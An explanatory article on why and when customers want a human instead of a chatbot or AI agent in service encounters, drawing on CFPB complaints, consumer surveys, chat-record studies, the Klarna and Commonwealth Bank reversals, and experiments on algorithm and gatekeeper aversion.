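# When people want a human instead of an AI in service encounters

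## Service encounters, AI agents and the ways to reach a person

In a service encounter, someone seeks help, a decision or a transaction from an organisation. For example, a customer might query a bill, or a claimant might ask why a benefit has stopped. Companies and public bodies now pass many of these exchanges to chatbots, automated systems that converse by text or voice. Banks did so on a large scale before the current generation of AI. According to *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and about 37% of the US population dealt with one in 2022. Some of the people who reach a chatbot would rather have a human, and it matters what they want the human for.

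### A disputed charge

In a January 2023 complaint to the CFPB, a customer described trying to dispute a transaction through a bank's chat service. The customer was told that the bank would open a dispute and pay a conditional credit within 48 hours. By the following Tuesday, no credit had arrived and the online account showed no dispute. In a second chat, the customer learned that nobody had opened one, and received the same 48-hour promise but no case number. Two days later, the customer was in a third chat, expected it to fail too, and complained of having no way to "contact a person who can actually resolve the situation".

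It is unclear from the complaint whether software or employees reading from a script ran those chats. The CFPB discusses the two together because either can miss a dispute that the customer words unexpectedly. Disclosure, or telling people that they are dealing with a machine, would have settled that question but would not have opened the dispute.

Suppose software did run the chats, and the bank had then let the customer through. That would be an escalation, the moment a case passes from software to a person. A customer can ask for one, but it can also happen without a request. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system under human supervision at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Monitoring software escalated a chat when the problem exceeded the system's abilities or the customer showed frustration, and a supervisor could also step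 in unprompted. The handover is the transfer itself, including what the person who takes over learns about the case. An employee who can read the earlier chats can start by opening the dispute, but one who can't must ask the customer to explain the problem again.

A human fallback is a guaranteed way to reach a person when the automated service fails or the customer refuses it. The bank's customer apparently had no such fallback. Some laws now require one, including a California rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

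### Menus, chatbots that answer and agents that act

The word chatbot covers systems of very different ability. A scripted menu follows a decision tree or list of keywords that the firm wrote in advance, and it works when the script covers the customer's problem. The CFPB compares using one to using a command line, because the customer has to know the right phrase. It uses the term "doom loops" for what happens when the script doesn't cover the problem. In one complaint, a person who had received a collection notice for a debt they did not owe tried the company's chat, which kept directing them to log in to an account they did not have.

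Other chatbots use a large language model, software that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such a chatbot can handle questions in a customer's own words, and can explain a bank's dispute policy to someone who has never used the word "dispute". Its explanation may be fluent but wrong, and if it can only answer questions, it cannot change the bank's records.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that converses with the customer and can also carry out tasks such as a refund. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) distinguishes the conversation from the "backend writes", the changes that the agent makes in the firm's own systems. The conversation affects how fast and smooth the service is, but the writes determine whether the outcome is correct. The bank's chats went tolerably well as conversation, but the write never happened.

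By late 2026 firms can buy agents that do make such changes. Amazon's cloud division added three capabilities to its customer service product on 30 November, and the functions named in the title of PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) are those a disputed purchase would require. The stated aim is to anticipate customers' requests and handle their cases through to the refund, according to Boero's *Avec l'IA d'Amazon, le service client devinera votre problème avant votre appel* (2026). Firms also use agents as the first point of contact. PYMNTS's *CarMax Lets AI Take the Call, Not the Sale* (2026) reports that the US used-car retailer sends every incoming customer call to an AI voice agent first and wants those agents to book appraisals and test drives.

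The reported scale of automation differs greatly between 2024 and 2026, so a finding about "chatbots" means little without the date and the type of system. In August 2024, Alibaba considered fewer than 10% of its chats suitable for its agent. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a deployed support agent whose average daily automation rate was between 84.4% and 87.8% over four weeks of monitoring. These figures come from different businesses and measure different things, so they do not establish a trend.

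### What people want when they want a human

Customers may ask for a human because they want a person to talk to. In a complaint to the CFPB, one customer whose money a company was holding objected that the company used bots to chat "instead of a human". People in that position may want someone to follow a complicated story or notice that they are upset.

Customers who ask for a human may also want a person to make a decision. Another customer tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant, and expected a late fee. More than sympathy, the customer needed someone with the power to take the payment or waive the fee. The CFPB suggests that automated systems may be less likely than people to waive fees or negotiate, and customers may well expect this. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) review earlier research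 for an experiment on cheating and report that people tend to see machines as rigid rule-followers and credit humans with discretion that draws on empathy or fairness.

Some customers also want a person who is accountable for the result and whom they can contact again. The bank's customer had received two assurances, neither of which was fulfilled, and had no case number to link either one to a person.

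These wishes often arise together, but an organisation can satisfy one without satisfying the others. A call-centre employee with no authority to give refunds offers the customer someone to talk to but no decision. A back-office reviewer may decide a claim without communicating with the claimant. According to Wang and colleagues, each chat handled by Alibaba's AI system had a designated worker who remained responsible for completing the service, so a customer could have an accountable person assigned to the chat and never meet them. A survey question about whether people "prefer a human" therefore combines several wishes, and a law that guarantees a conversation with a person may not change who or what makes the decision.

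### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Much of the academic work on whether people prefer humans to machines began with forecasting. The term "algorithm aversion", which means choosing a person over an algorithm that performs as well or better, comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done, using the students' application data. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 such predictions and saw the true results. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. They would have earned $1.78 on average with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with their own. Yet participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

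Later writers often cited that result as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that participants who had not seen the model perform had mostly chosen it. They use "algorithm appreciation" to mean giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth), and varied only its label. They then measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then revised to 152 had moved 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight on advice of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was said to come from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it was said to come from other people. The effect shrank when participants could choose their own estimate over the algorithm's.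 Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Neither result carries over easily to customer service. Participants in an advice experiment receive a number and make the decision themselves, whereas customers have a problem that only the organisation can fix. Logg and colleagues also held the quality of the advice constant, but in real service the quality differs. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people to recall a recent service episode. Chatbots had resolved 34–42% of the requests and live agents 79–87%. Chatbots were much quicker to reach, with 77–79% of their users waiting less than a minute, compared with 24–33% of those who dealt with a person. These figures rely on memory and describe older systems, but if they are roughly right, customers who held out for a person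 were often making a reasonable choice rather than showing algorithm aversion.

Customers often have to go through a chatbot first and, if it fails them, join a queue for a person. Some people avoid the chatbot for that reason alone (gatekeeper aversion). Wang and colleagues observe that human correction of AI has mostly been studied in fields such as medical imaging, where the person who steps in has an error to put right. In customer service, that person may also face a customer who is angry about the chatbot's failure.

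### Containment and resolution

Service encounters also differ from advice experiments because the organisation has money at stake in the answer. Many firms judge a chatbot by containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. Ada, a company that sells customer service software, criticises the measure because it counts anyone who leaves the conversation, whether or not the chatbot solved the problem. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics*, also a vendor's page, lists ways this happens: the customer gives up, gets caught in a loop of misunderstanding, or finishes with the chatbot and then phones. Both companies use this criticism to sell products, but it follows from the definition of containment, under which all of the bank's chats were contained if software ran them.

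A firm can better gauge whether it resolved customers' problems by tracking the retrial rate, the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set time. At Alibaba, with a limit of seven days, the rate was 43% across some 680,000 chats in August 2024. Human workers handled the great majority of those chats, so problems also go unresolved when people handle them. The rate doesn't capture customers who give up for good.

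A high rate of automation also doesn't guarantee correct handling. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, domain experts found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of the interactions handled by the newly trained agent, compared with 25.9% in the control group. A separate check found critical errors in 0.7% of segments. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tested agents on simulated complaints, found that an agent can keep a customer talking for many turns without moving towards a solution. A firm that tracked only whether customers stayed in the chat would miss this.

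Some of the divergence may be deliberate. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) analyses service organisations in which first-level staff have limited authority to pay out. A customer who wants more must escalate, which takes time and patience. Some customers decide that the claim is not worth the effort, and the firm keeps the money. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) gives the example of a call centre whose agents could offer only a replacement or an update on an order. Anyone who insisted on a refund had to ring the company's US headquarters during business hours. The article also notes that women, African Americans and Latinos may face more hassle with customer service, in which case the savings come disproportionately from them. In the firm's defence, hassle also discourages illegitimate claims, as the University of Minnesota notes in its summary of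 the research.

Dukes and Zhu's model concerns tiers of human staff, but a chatbot without authority to refund would fit the bottom tier just as well and cost less. The CFPB cites an estimate that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction. It also raises the possibility that some firms replace people with software to limit write-offs, though it offers no direct evidence of that motive. Competition is only a weak deterrent, because customers seldom discover how hard it is to reach a person until something goes wrong, long after they chose their bank. AI agents that can issue refunds could remove much of the hassle if firms let them, but that is a financial decision that better software won't settle.

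### Kinds of evidence

Surveys record stated preferences, or what people say they want. They cover many people and sectors, but answering "a human" has no consequences for respondents, who may be thinking of a scripted menu from years ago. Company records show what customers did, including how often they escalated and whether they came back. But firms define these measures themselves, and easy cases tend to go to the chatbot, so a raw comparison between chatbot and staff can mislead in either direction.

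Experiments with incentivised choices measure revealed preferences, meaning what people choose when the choice has consequences for them. In the experiments of Kagan and colleagues, for example, participants who picked the slower channel did wait longer. This design can separate dislike of the machine from dislike of a two-stage process, though the stakes are a few minutes of waiting and a small payment. Other laboratory experiments vary the task, the outcome or the customer's mood one at a time. They provide the best evidence on causes, but many ask people to imagine an encounter.

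Field experiments use real encounters and random assignment, which makes them the strongest evidence on how a given system affected the people who used it. The conclusions they support depend on what the researchers randomised. Alibaba randomly assigned workers, not customers, so its experiment measures the effect of giving a worker an AI system to supervise. It does not show which customers would have chosen that system.

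## What surveys and company records show

In most of the recent surveys, a majority prefers a person to a machine, but the size of that majority depends heavily on the wording of the question. Company records are harder to summarise because companies choose which ones to publish.

### Why people who like AI still want a person

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business buyers in February and March 2026. Half said service was easier when companies used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that compose their own replies), but 87% said it was essential for those companies to offer a way to reach a human. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% held both views.

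The two answers are compatible because one is about how service usually goes and the other is about what happens when it fails. Suppose an AI agent solves nine problems out of ten faster than a call centre would. A customer could say that it makes service easier and still insist on a human for the tenth problem, which may be the one with the most money at stake. The 87% want the option of a human, but far fewer may use it in any given week. Gartner also asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds. The most common answer was the ability to switch to a human, so offering that option might lead more of them to use the AI.

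In September 2026 Gartner reported that only 27% of customers in the same survey would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If people act on this, someone who gave up on a company's scripted menu in 2023 may never find out that the company now has an AI agent that can issue refunds. This might help explain why, as Gartner reported in July, the use of companies' own chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022, although the technology had improved enormously. Another possible reason is that many of those chatbots still only answer questions, while 58% of customers who use generative AI said they had used it to complete a task for them.

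Customers are willing to use some AI tools. In their most recent service interaction, they were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini as the company's own chatbot, and use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. These tools can explain a bank's rules or draft a complaint, but they usually can't see the customer's account. Gartner notes that customers still come to the company for transactions and complex problems.

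### How the question changes the answer

The companies behind these surveys have something to sell. Gartner sells research and advice to managers whose chatbots disappoint customers. Verint sells software that automates customer service, and its employee Ballard concludes in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* that companies need better automation. AnswerConnect sells a call-answering service staffed by people, and its *AI is transforming the customer experience, but what do real customers think* (2026) emphasises how much people want human contact. The analyst firm Metrigy sells research on customer service technology. HubSpot, which ran a survey with SurveyMonkey that Customer Experience Dive reported, sells customer service software. SurveyMonkey sells tools for collecting customers' opinions, and its *Customer service trends & statistics for 2026* recommends that companies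 collect more of those opinions.

| Survey | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ballard, for Verint | A person or AI | 61% prefer a person |
| Ballard, for Verint | Automated self-service that fully resolves the issue (asked of those who prefer a person) | 69% would switch to it |
| Metrigy | A person or an AI agent | 84.9% prefer a person |
| Metrigy | The same, with a guarantee that either would resolve the issue | 80.1% prefer a person |
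| HubSpot, in Customer Experience Dive | A person or AI, with the same outcome and wait | About 80% prefer a person |
| AnswerConnect | A person or AI | 85% prefer a person |

The results from Verint and Metrigy seem to contradict each other. Verint surveyed 5,000 US consumers in early 2026. If 69% of the 61% who preferred a person would switch to automated service that worked, only about 19% of all respondents would still want a person. Metrigy seems to have asked its respondents about the same condition, and 80% still wanted a person.

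Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between accepting a machine and preferring one. Verint asked people whether they would switch to a machine that solved their problem, while Metrigy asked them to choose between a machine and a person who would both solve it. Someone could say yes to Verint's question and still choose the person in Metrigy's. Verint also asked about "automated self-service", which may bring to mind paying a bill on a website, whereas an "AI agent" suggests a conversation. Verint's figure is the better guide to how many people would accept a good machine, and Metrigy's to how many would choose one if a person were equally available. In practice, customers usually have to wait longer for a person.

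The effect of wording is even greater among young people. In Verint's survey, 59% of people aged 18 to 34 preferred AI, while as many as 77% in the older groups preferred a person. When SurveyMonkey asked 2,017 US adults in December 2025 to assume that speed and quality would be the same, only 14% of Generation Z and 11% of millennials preferred AI, compared with 7% of Generation X and 4% of baby boomers. Younger people were more open to AI in both surveys, but a majority of them preferred it in Verint's and only a small minority did in SurveyMonkey's. SurveyMonkey's condition may explain much of this difference. The few respondents who preferred AI most often cited its availability (41%) and speed (37%), so asking people to assume equal speed removes one of the main reasons to choose AI.

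Both surveys also include figures that are unclear or inconsistent. Verint reports that preference for a person rose by 18% in a year among young people, but doesn't make clear whether that means 18 percentage points. The share rose to 41%, either from 23% if the increase was in percentage points or from about 35% if it was relative. SurveyMonkey reports that 79% of Americans strongly prefer a person, but gives 70% for women and 60% for men. The overall figure can't be higher than both, so the figures for women and men must come from a different question or contain an error.

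Preferences also depend on the task. For a billing dispute, 85% of SurveyMonkey's respondents preferred a person and 5% preferred AI. For questions about prices, 71% preferred a person and 12% AI, and for giving negative feedback, 67% and 13%. In other SurveyMonkey research, 59% of people were happy to use AI to return an item. A return and a billing dispute can both end in a refund, but in a dispute the company may refuse, and the customer may want someone who can be persuaded.

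Questions about access to a human give more consistent results than questions about preference. In a 2025 Kinsta survey that SurveyMonkey cites, 89% said companies should always offer the option of a human, which is close to Gartner's 87%. Twilio, which sells communications software, found that 78% think it is important to be able to switch from an AI agent to a person. These companies have different products and asked different questions, so their rough agreement is some evidence that people do want access to a human.

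People give milder answers when pollsters ask what they would do than when pollsters ask what they prefer. Although 85% of AnswerConnect's 6,000 respondents preferred a person, only 31% said they would hang up on AI. ServiceForge's *Keep Service Human* (2025) used the same pollster and number of respondents, and found that 29% would hang up, 33% would continue and 33% were unsure. ServiceForge describes the 29% as "1 in 3" and warns businesses that each of those callers is a lost job. In the same survey, 83% said they had at some point asked for a person instead of a machine. That question is more informative than the one about hanging up because it concerns past behaviour, but it counts a person who asked once in ten years the same as one who asks every time.

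Polls by organisations with no stake in the answer are much harder to find. *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026) cites a survey of 1,031 Australians in which 78% had used automated customer service and only 39% were satisfied with it. Septianto is an academic but does not name the pollster.

Evidence on public services is thinner still, because the opinion surveys above are mostly about businesses. Public bodies are automating too. Septianto reports that self-service AI supported 55% of customer enquiries at government-owned Australia Post in 2025. Unlike shoppers, people claiming benefits can't switch to another provider if they dislike a chatbot. They may therefore care more about reaching a person, or they may tolerate a machine because they have no alternative. Consumer surveys can't show which is true.

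### Half a million chats with a shoe retailer

Records of real chats avoid the problem of hypothetical answers. For *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, Astvansh obtained all 545,987 chat sessions that a US shoe retailer recorded between September 2020 and August 2021. The retailer's chatbot could answer only basic questions, so it was far weaker than the AI agents of 2026.

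Astvansh analysed 478,781 chats after removing empty and test sessions. In 71% of them the customer dealt only with the chatbot, in 20% the chatbot transferred the customer to an employee, and in 8% the customer dealt only with an employee. Of the chats that began with the chatbot, 78% never reached a person, a figure a manager could report as containment. Astvansh did not measure whether those customers had solved their problems or were satisfied.

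Astvansh used software to sort the customers' words into six topics: orders, coupons, products, shipping, accounts and payments. Shipping and payment were missing from the chatbot's side of the conversation, and Astvansh concludes that customers prefer a person when they want detailed information or have something sensitive to discuss. A simpler explanation is that the retailer may not have given the chatbot anything to say about shipping or payment, in which case customers with those questions needed an employee whatever they preferred.

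Astvansh then compared the wording of customers' messages with that of the replies in the 96,833 chats that passed from the chatbot to an employee. The employees' messages were closer to the customers' than the chatbot's were on measures of shared words, spelling and meaning. Both sides wrote mainly about the same topic in 58% of the chats with an employee and 43% of those with the chatbot. Astvansh also tested whether customers were more engaged when the topics matched. He took a short gap between a customer's messages as a sign of engagement, although an impatient customer also types quickly. Knowing whether the topics matched barely helped to predict the gap, reducing the model's typical error from 12.86 seconds to 12.76.

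The comparison between chatbot and employee does not show cause and effect, because nobody assigned customers to one or the other at random. The 96,833 transferred chats are an especially unfair test, since the chatbot had already failed or the customer had refused it. The retailer also launched the chatbot on 14 December 2020, three months after the data begin, so every earlier chat went to an employee. Some chats therefore involved only an employee because of their date, and these include much of the Christmas shopping season. To learn whether employees served customers better, the retailer would have had to send similar customers to the chatbot and to employees at the same time and check whether they got what they came for.

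### Klarna

Critics of automation often cite two companies that publicly reversed a decision to replace service staff with AI. The better known is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. It launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024 and soon announced that it did the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he also promised customers would always be able to reach a human. That promise is voluntary and Klarna can withdraw it, whereas California's law will require companies to provide access to a human from 2027.

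The hiring was much smaller than the headlines suggested. Siemiatkowski said the company had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot that let them choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from freelance service agents, was still not replacing employees who left.

A week later Siemiatkowski told a journalist that the headlines were wrong. Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *Klarna CEO* that the company was hiring people for difficult conversations it had previously outsourced, while giving the chatbot more to do, such as telling people why Klarna had rejected them for certain services. The chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats and resolved them in two minutes on average, compared with eleven for human agents. Klarna also reported that customers were equally satisfied with both, and that repeat enquiries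 had fallen by 25%.

Klarna's chatbot handles the simple questions, such as whether a payment went through, and human agents handle the rest, so the chatbot's shorter time is unsurprising. Equal satisfaction could even mean that the chatbot serves customers less well, if customers with easy problems are generally easier to please.

Klarna's financial record is also ambiguous. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, the company said its chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Yet customer service and operations cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Active users grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about 10%, but it is unclear how much of that drop came from the chatbot. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst, said customers had complained that the chatbot gave generic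 answers and could not handle complicated questions. She also wondered whether Klarna had presented its savings with its stock market listing in mind.

Klarna has continued to automate since then. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, with no layoffs because about 20% of employees leave each year. Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?* reports that by August 2026 the company was saying its chatbot did the work of 1,000 full-time agents.

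### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The second, smaller reversal was at Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its enquiries line. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the case to the workplace relations tribunal, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

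In August the bank withdrew the cuts and told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it let the employees choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, still warned that this was "no victory lap", according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

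A year later the bank was using much more AI in customer service. Septianto reports that the bank's AI platform was handling more than two million conversations a month by September 2026. The bank already used an AI agent in its retail business to direct customers to the right kind of support, and in July it announced plans to use the agent in other parts of the bank, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

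The bank has also cut more than 1,000 jobs in 2026 by the union's count, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). These cuts fell mainly on technology staff, so they don't show that the voice bot now does the work of the 45. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. In November a parliamentary committee called the heads of Australia's four largest banks to two days of hearings. Job losses to AI and offshoring were expected to dominate, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

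### What the reversals prove

Both companies admitted an embarrassing mistake, which makes the admissions more credible than their claims of success. Klarna cut human service so far that its own chief executive noticed the loss of quality, and Commonwealth Bank misjudged how much work its voice bot would leave for people. If the union was right about the calls, the bank's mistake also affected customers, who were phoning an understaffed service.

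Neither admission shows that customers rejected AI. Calls to the bank could have risen because the voice bot was failing, or because of a new fee or a wave of scams. Klarna never published an experiment comparing its service with and without more human agents. Companies may also change course for financial reasons, which seem to be common. In a separate survey in early 2026, Gartner found that only 24% of customer service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI.

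The two cases are also unrepresentative, because journalists report on companies that change their minds and seldom on those that keep their chatbots. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often automation goes wrong. They are poor examples of a return to human service, since both companies expanded their AI service afterwards. Klarna in particular came to use people to complement its chatbot, for the conversations it handles badly.

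### Customers who are missing from the figures

Customers' answers to hypothetical questions can differ widely from their behaviour. In Gartner's survey, 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service interaction. Gartner attributes the gap to bad experiences, but part of it must be that some customers had no chatbot to use. The 42% in Kinsta's survey who said they would be willing to pay extra for access to a human were also answering a hypothetical question, so their answers should be treated with the same caution.

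Online surveys may understate how many customers need a person, because they miss people who never fill in online forms, and those people probably also find chatbots hardest to use. SurveyMonkey, for example, recruited its respondents from an online panel that was not a random sample. It weighted the results to match the US population by age, sex, race, education and region, but weighting cannot correct for leaving these people out.

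Companies' records are selective in a different way. Commonwealth Bank's figure of two million conversations a month measures volume, and would be the same if half of the customers had hung up in frustration. Klarna's satisfaction scores would be more informative if the company broke them down by type of problem. Recollections such as those that Kagan and colleagues collected at least cover whether the company solved the customer's problem.

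Customers who give up are the hardest to find in any of these sources. Before analysing the shoe retailer's chats, Astvansh had to discard 60,862 sessions that the customer closed before the chat window loaded and 6,141 in which neither the customer nor the employee wrote anything. These were 12% of all sessions. Some were surely accidental clicks, but in others the customer may have lost patience.

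Suppose that 100 customers contact a company. The chatbot helps 60 of them, 25 reach an employee, and 15 give up. The company records 75% containment because it counts everyone who didn't reach an employee, including the 15 who gave up. If it sends its satisfaction survey only to customers who finish a chat, it leaves those 15 out. They also lower the retrial rate, because they never come back. Klarna's 25% fall in repeat enquiries could mean that the chatbot was solving more problems or that more customers had stopped trying. Klarna could find out only by contacting the people who left.

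## Choosing between a chatbot now and a person later

Kagan and colleagues treated the choice between a quick but unreliable chatbot and a slower but more reliable person as a calculation of waiting time. Surveys can ask about this preference without making anyone wait, but participants in these experiments had to sit through some of the waits they chose. They avoided the chatbot more often than the calculation justified, mostly because of the risk of having to go through a second stage. Much less of their reluctance came from the first stage being a machine.

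### How long each route takes

A customer who chooses a person spends time in the queue and then time with the person. A customer who chooses the chatbot spends time with the chatbot and, if it fails, has to queue for a person as well. If p is the probability that the chatbot succeeds, the average times are:

- Person: queue + service
- Chatbot: time with the chatbot + (1 − p) × (queue after failure + service by a person)

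Suppose every stage takes 20 seconds. The person then takes 40 seconds. The chatbot takes 20 seconds if it succeeds and 60 if it fails, which averages 20 + (1 − p) × 40. The two routes take equally long on average when p is 0.5, and the chatbot is faster on average when p is higher. The next table gives the chatbot's average time in seconds for different success rates and waits after a failure.

| Chatbot's success rate | No wait after failure | 20-second wait | 40-second wait |
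|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 75% | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 90% | 22 | 24 | 26 |

Even a chatbot that solves a quarter of problems is faster on average than waiting 40 seconds for a person, if customers skip the queue when it fails. If it solves 90%, the wait after a failure hardly affects the average, though it still matters to the customers who have to wait.

If trying the chatbot first doesn't change how long the queue and the service take, the chatbot saves time on average when its success rate is higher than the time it takes divided by the total time with a person, including the queue. In the example, the break-even rate is 20 divided by 40, or 50%. If a chatbot took three minutes and a person took fifteen, the chatbot would need to succeed more than 20% of the time. If the company answered the phone immediately and the call took three minutes, a chatbot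 that also took three minutes could not save time.

This means a company can make its chatbot more attractive by letting the queue for a person grow. Customers would then choose the chatbot more often but be worse off, so a high rate of chatbot use is weak evidence that customers are happy with it.

### How well the calculation fits real service

The calculation assumes that a person always solves the problem and that customers always reach a person when the chatbot fails. But in the survey by Kagan and colleagues, live agents solved only 79–87% of requests and chatbots 34–42%. At those rates, a chatbot saves time only if using it takes less than about two-fifths as long as waiting for and dealing with a person.

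Outcomes after a failure also varied. Kagan and colleagues found in June 2022 that, among people who had used a chatbot, 23% were transferred to another agent, 30% had to call a different number, and 13% never had their problem solved. In July 2023 the figures were 27%, 14% and 17%. Finding a number and starting again probably takes longer than the second queue in the model. Most chatbot users also said that the company had not offered them a choice of route (73% in 2022 and 61% in 2023).

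Both waves are old. The first took place before ChatGPT's release and the second before AI agents that can issue refunds were common.

The reasons people gave may have aged better. In the second wave, 54% said they preferred live agents because the agents could handle more complicated requests, and only 16% because they liked interacting with a human. Another 17% preferred chatbots because they were faster to reach, and 12% because they did not like interacting with a human. Respondents had to choose one of the four answers, so someone who wanted both a more capable agent and human contact could report only one of those reasons. Still, about three-quarters of those who preferred a person gave a reason that would no longer apply if chatbots were capable enough.

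### Thirty-three choices

For their first experiment, Kagan and colleagues recruited 771 people in the United States through an online platform and analysed the choices of the 597 who passed their checks. Participants had no real problem to solve and "received service" by responding to on-screen prompts while a progress bar filled. The chatbot consisted of a label and a set of prompts and did not use a language model.

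After trying both routes, each participant made 33 choices in three sets of eleven. In one set, the chatbot's success rate rose from 25% to 75%. In another, the time with the chatbot fell from 30 seconds to 10, and in the third, the wait after a failure fell from 40 seconds to zero. Some participants faced the same choices with all the times doubled. In every set, the person was faster on average in the first five choices, the chatbot was faster in the last five, and the two tied in the sixth. Someone who cared only about average time would therefore choose the chatbot about 5.5 times out of 11.

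The software then randomly picked one choice from each set, and the participant had to go through all three before leaving. Payment was fixed, so anyone who had chosen a slower route spent extra time for no extra pay.

Different participants saw different versions of the choice, and the comparison between versions separates three motives:

- In the version with certain times, the two routes had no names and the split route always included both stages. If participants avoided it when it was no slower, they disliked the interruption itself (transfer aversion).
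- In the version with uncertain times, the routes still had no names, but the second stage came only if the first one failed. Any further drop in the use of the split route shows a dislike of not knowing how long service will take (risk aversion).
- In the labelled version, the routes were called "Live Agent" and "Chatbot". Any further drop shows algorithm aversion.

Gatekeeper aversion combines transfer aversion and risk aversion. A human receptionist who might not be able to help could provoke both, because neither depends on the gatekeeper being a machine.

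### Why participants avoided the split route

Transfer aversion was clear but small. When the times were known for certain, participants chose the split route 4.47 times out of 11 in the short version and 4.32 times in the long version, compared with the 5.5 expected if they had no aversion. Each step in a set changed the difference between the routes by two seconds, or four in the long version, so participants would accept roughly two extra seconds in 40, or five in 80, to avoid the interruption.

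Dislike of effort may explain part of this. In two of the three sets, when the total times were equal, the split route meant 30 seconds of responding to prompts and 10 of queueing, while the single route meant 20 of each. Queueing took less effort, and the researchers' estimates suggest that participants minded it less. The extra effort is realistic, since a customer who has to explain a problem twice faces a similar burden, but disliking that effort isn't quite the same as disliking a transfer.

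Uncertainty had a larger effect. When the second stage became a matter of chance, participants chose the split route much less often, even though the average times were the same. Across all the versions, when the split route was faster on average, the share of participants who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if they had all chosen only to save time.

Kagan and colleagues also used the labelled version and two variants of it to estimate how heavily participants weighed each kind of delay. A second with the chatbot counted the same as a second with the person, but a second spent queueing or being served after the chatbot had failed counted 1.23 times as much as it otherwise would. With 20-second stages, these estimates imply that the chatbot would have to succeed about 64% of the time for the typical participant to be indifferent between the routes, compared with 50% for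 someone who only wanted to save time. At 64%, the chatbot route takes about 34 seconds on average, so the typical participant would need to save nearly six seconds out of 40 to accept the risk.

It is debatable whether this is a mistake. A customer with ten minutes before a meeting may sensibly prefer a call that will take eight minutes to a chatbot that could take two or twelve. Average time is the right measure only for someone who can fit in the longer wait as easily as the shorter one. Participants in the experiment had little reason to fear a long wait, since the longest lasted a minute or two, but they may have been following a habit from real life, where that fear makes sense.

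### How much was dislike of machines

Before the main experiment, Kagan and colleagues tested whether people disliked the chatbot when it performed exactly as well as the live agent. In one test, 113 people spent 20 seconds with each and then chose one for another 40 seconds. Almost half, 56, chose the live agent. In the other test, 100 people chose between two otherwise identical processes, each with a 50% chance of needing a second stage, and 49 chose the one that started with the live agent.

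Tests of this size could miss a bias of up to about ten percentage points, but they rule out a preference as strong as the one in Metrigy's survey, where 80% preferred a person even with a guarantee that either would solve the problem. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the "live agent" in these tests was also only a label and some prompts. It couldn't listen, use discretion or take responsibility, so participants had no reason to prefer it except a dislike of the word "chatbot". The tests show that this dislike is weak, but they can't measure how much people value a real person.

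In the main experiment, labelling the routes made no detectable difference to participants' choices when the times were short. When the times were twice as long, participants were less likely to choose the route labelled as a chatbot than the same route without a label. Kagan and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion when more is at stake, meaning that people who dislike a two-stage process dislike it more when a machine runs the first stage.

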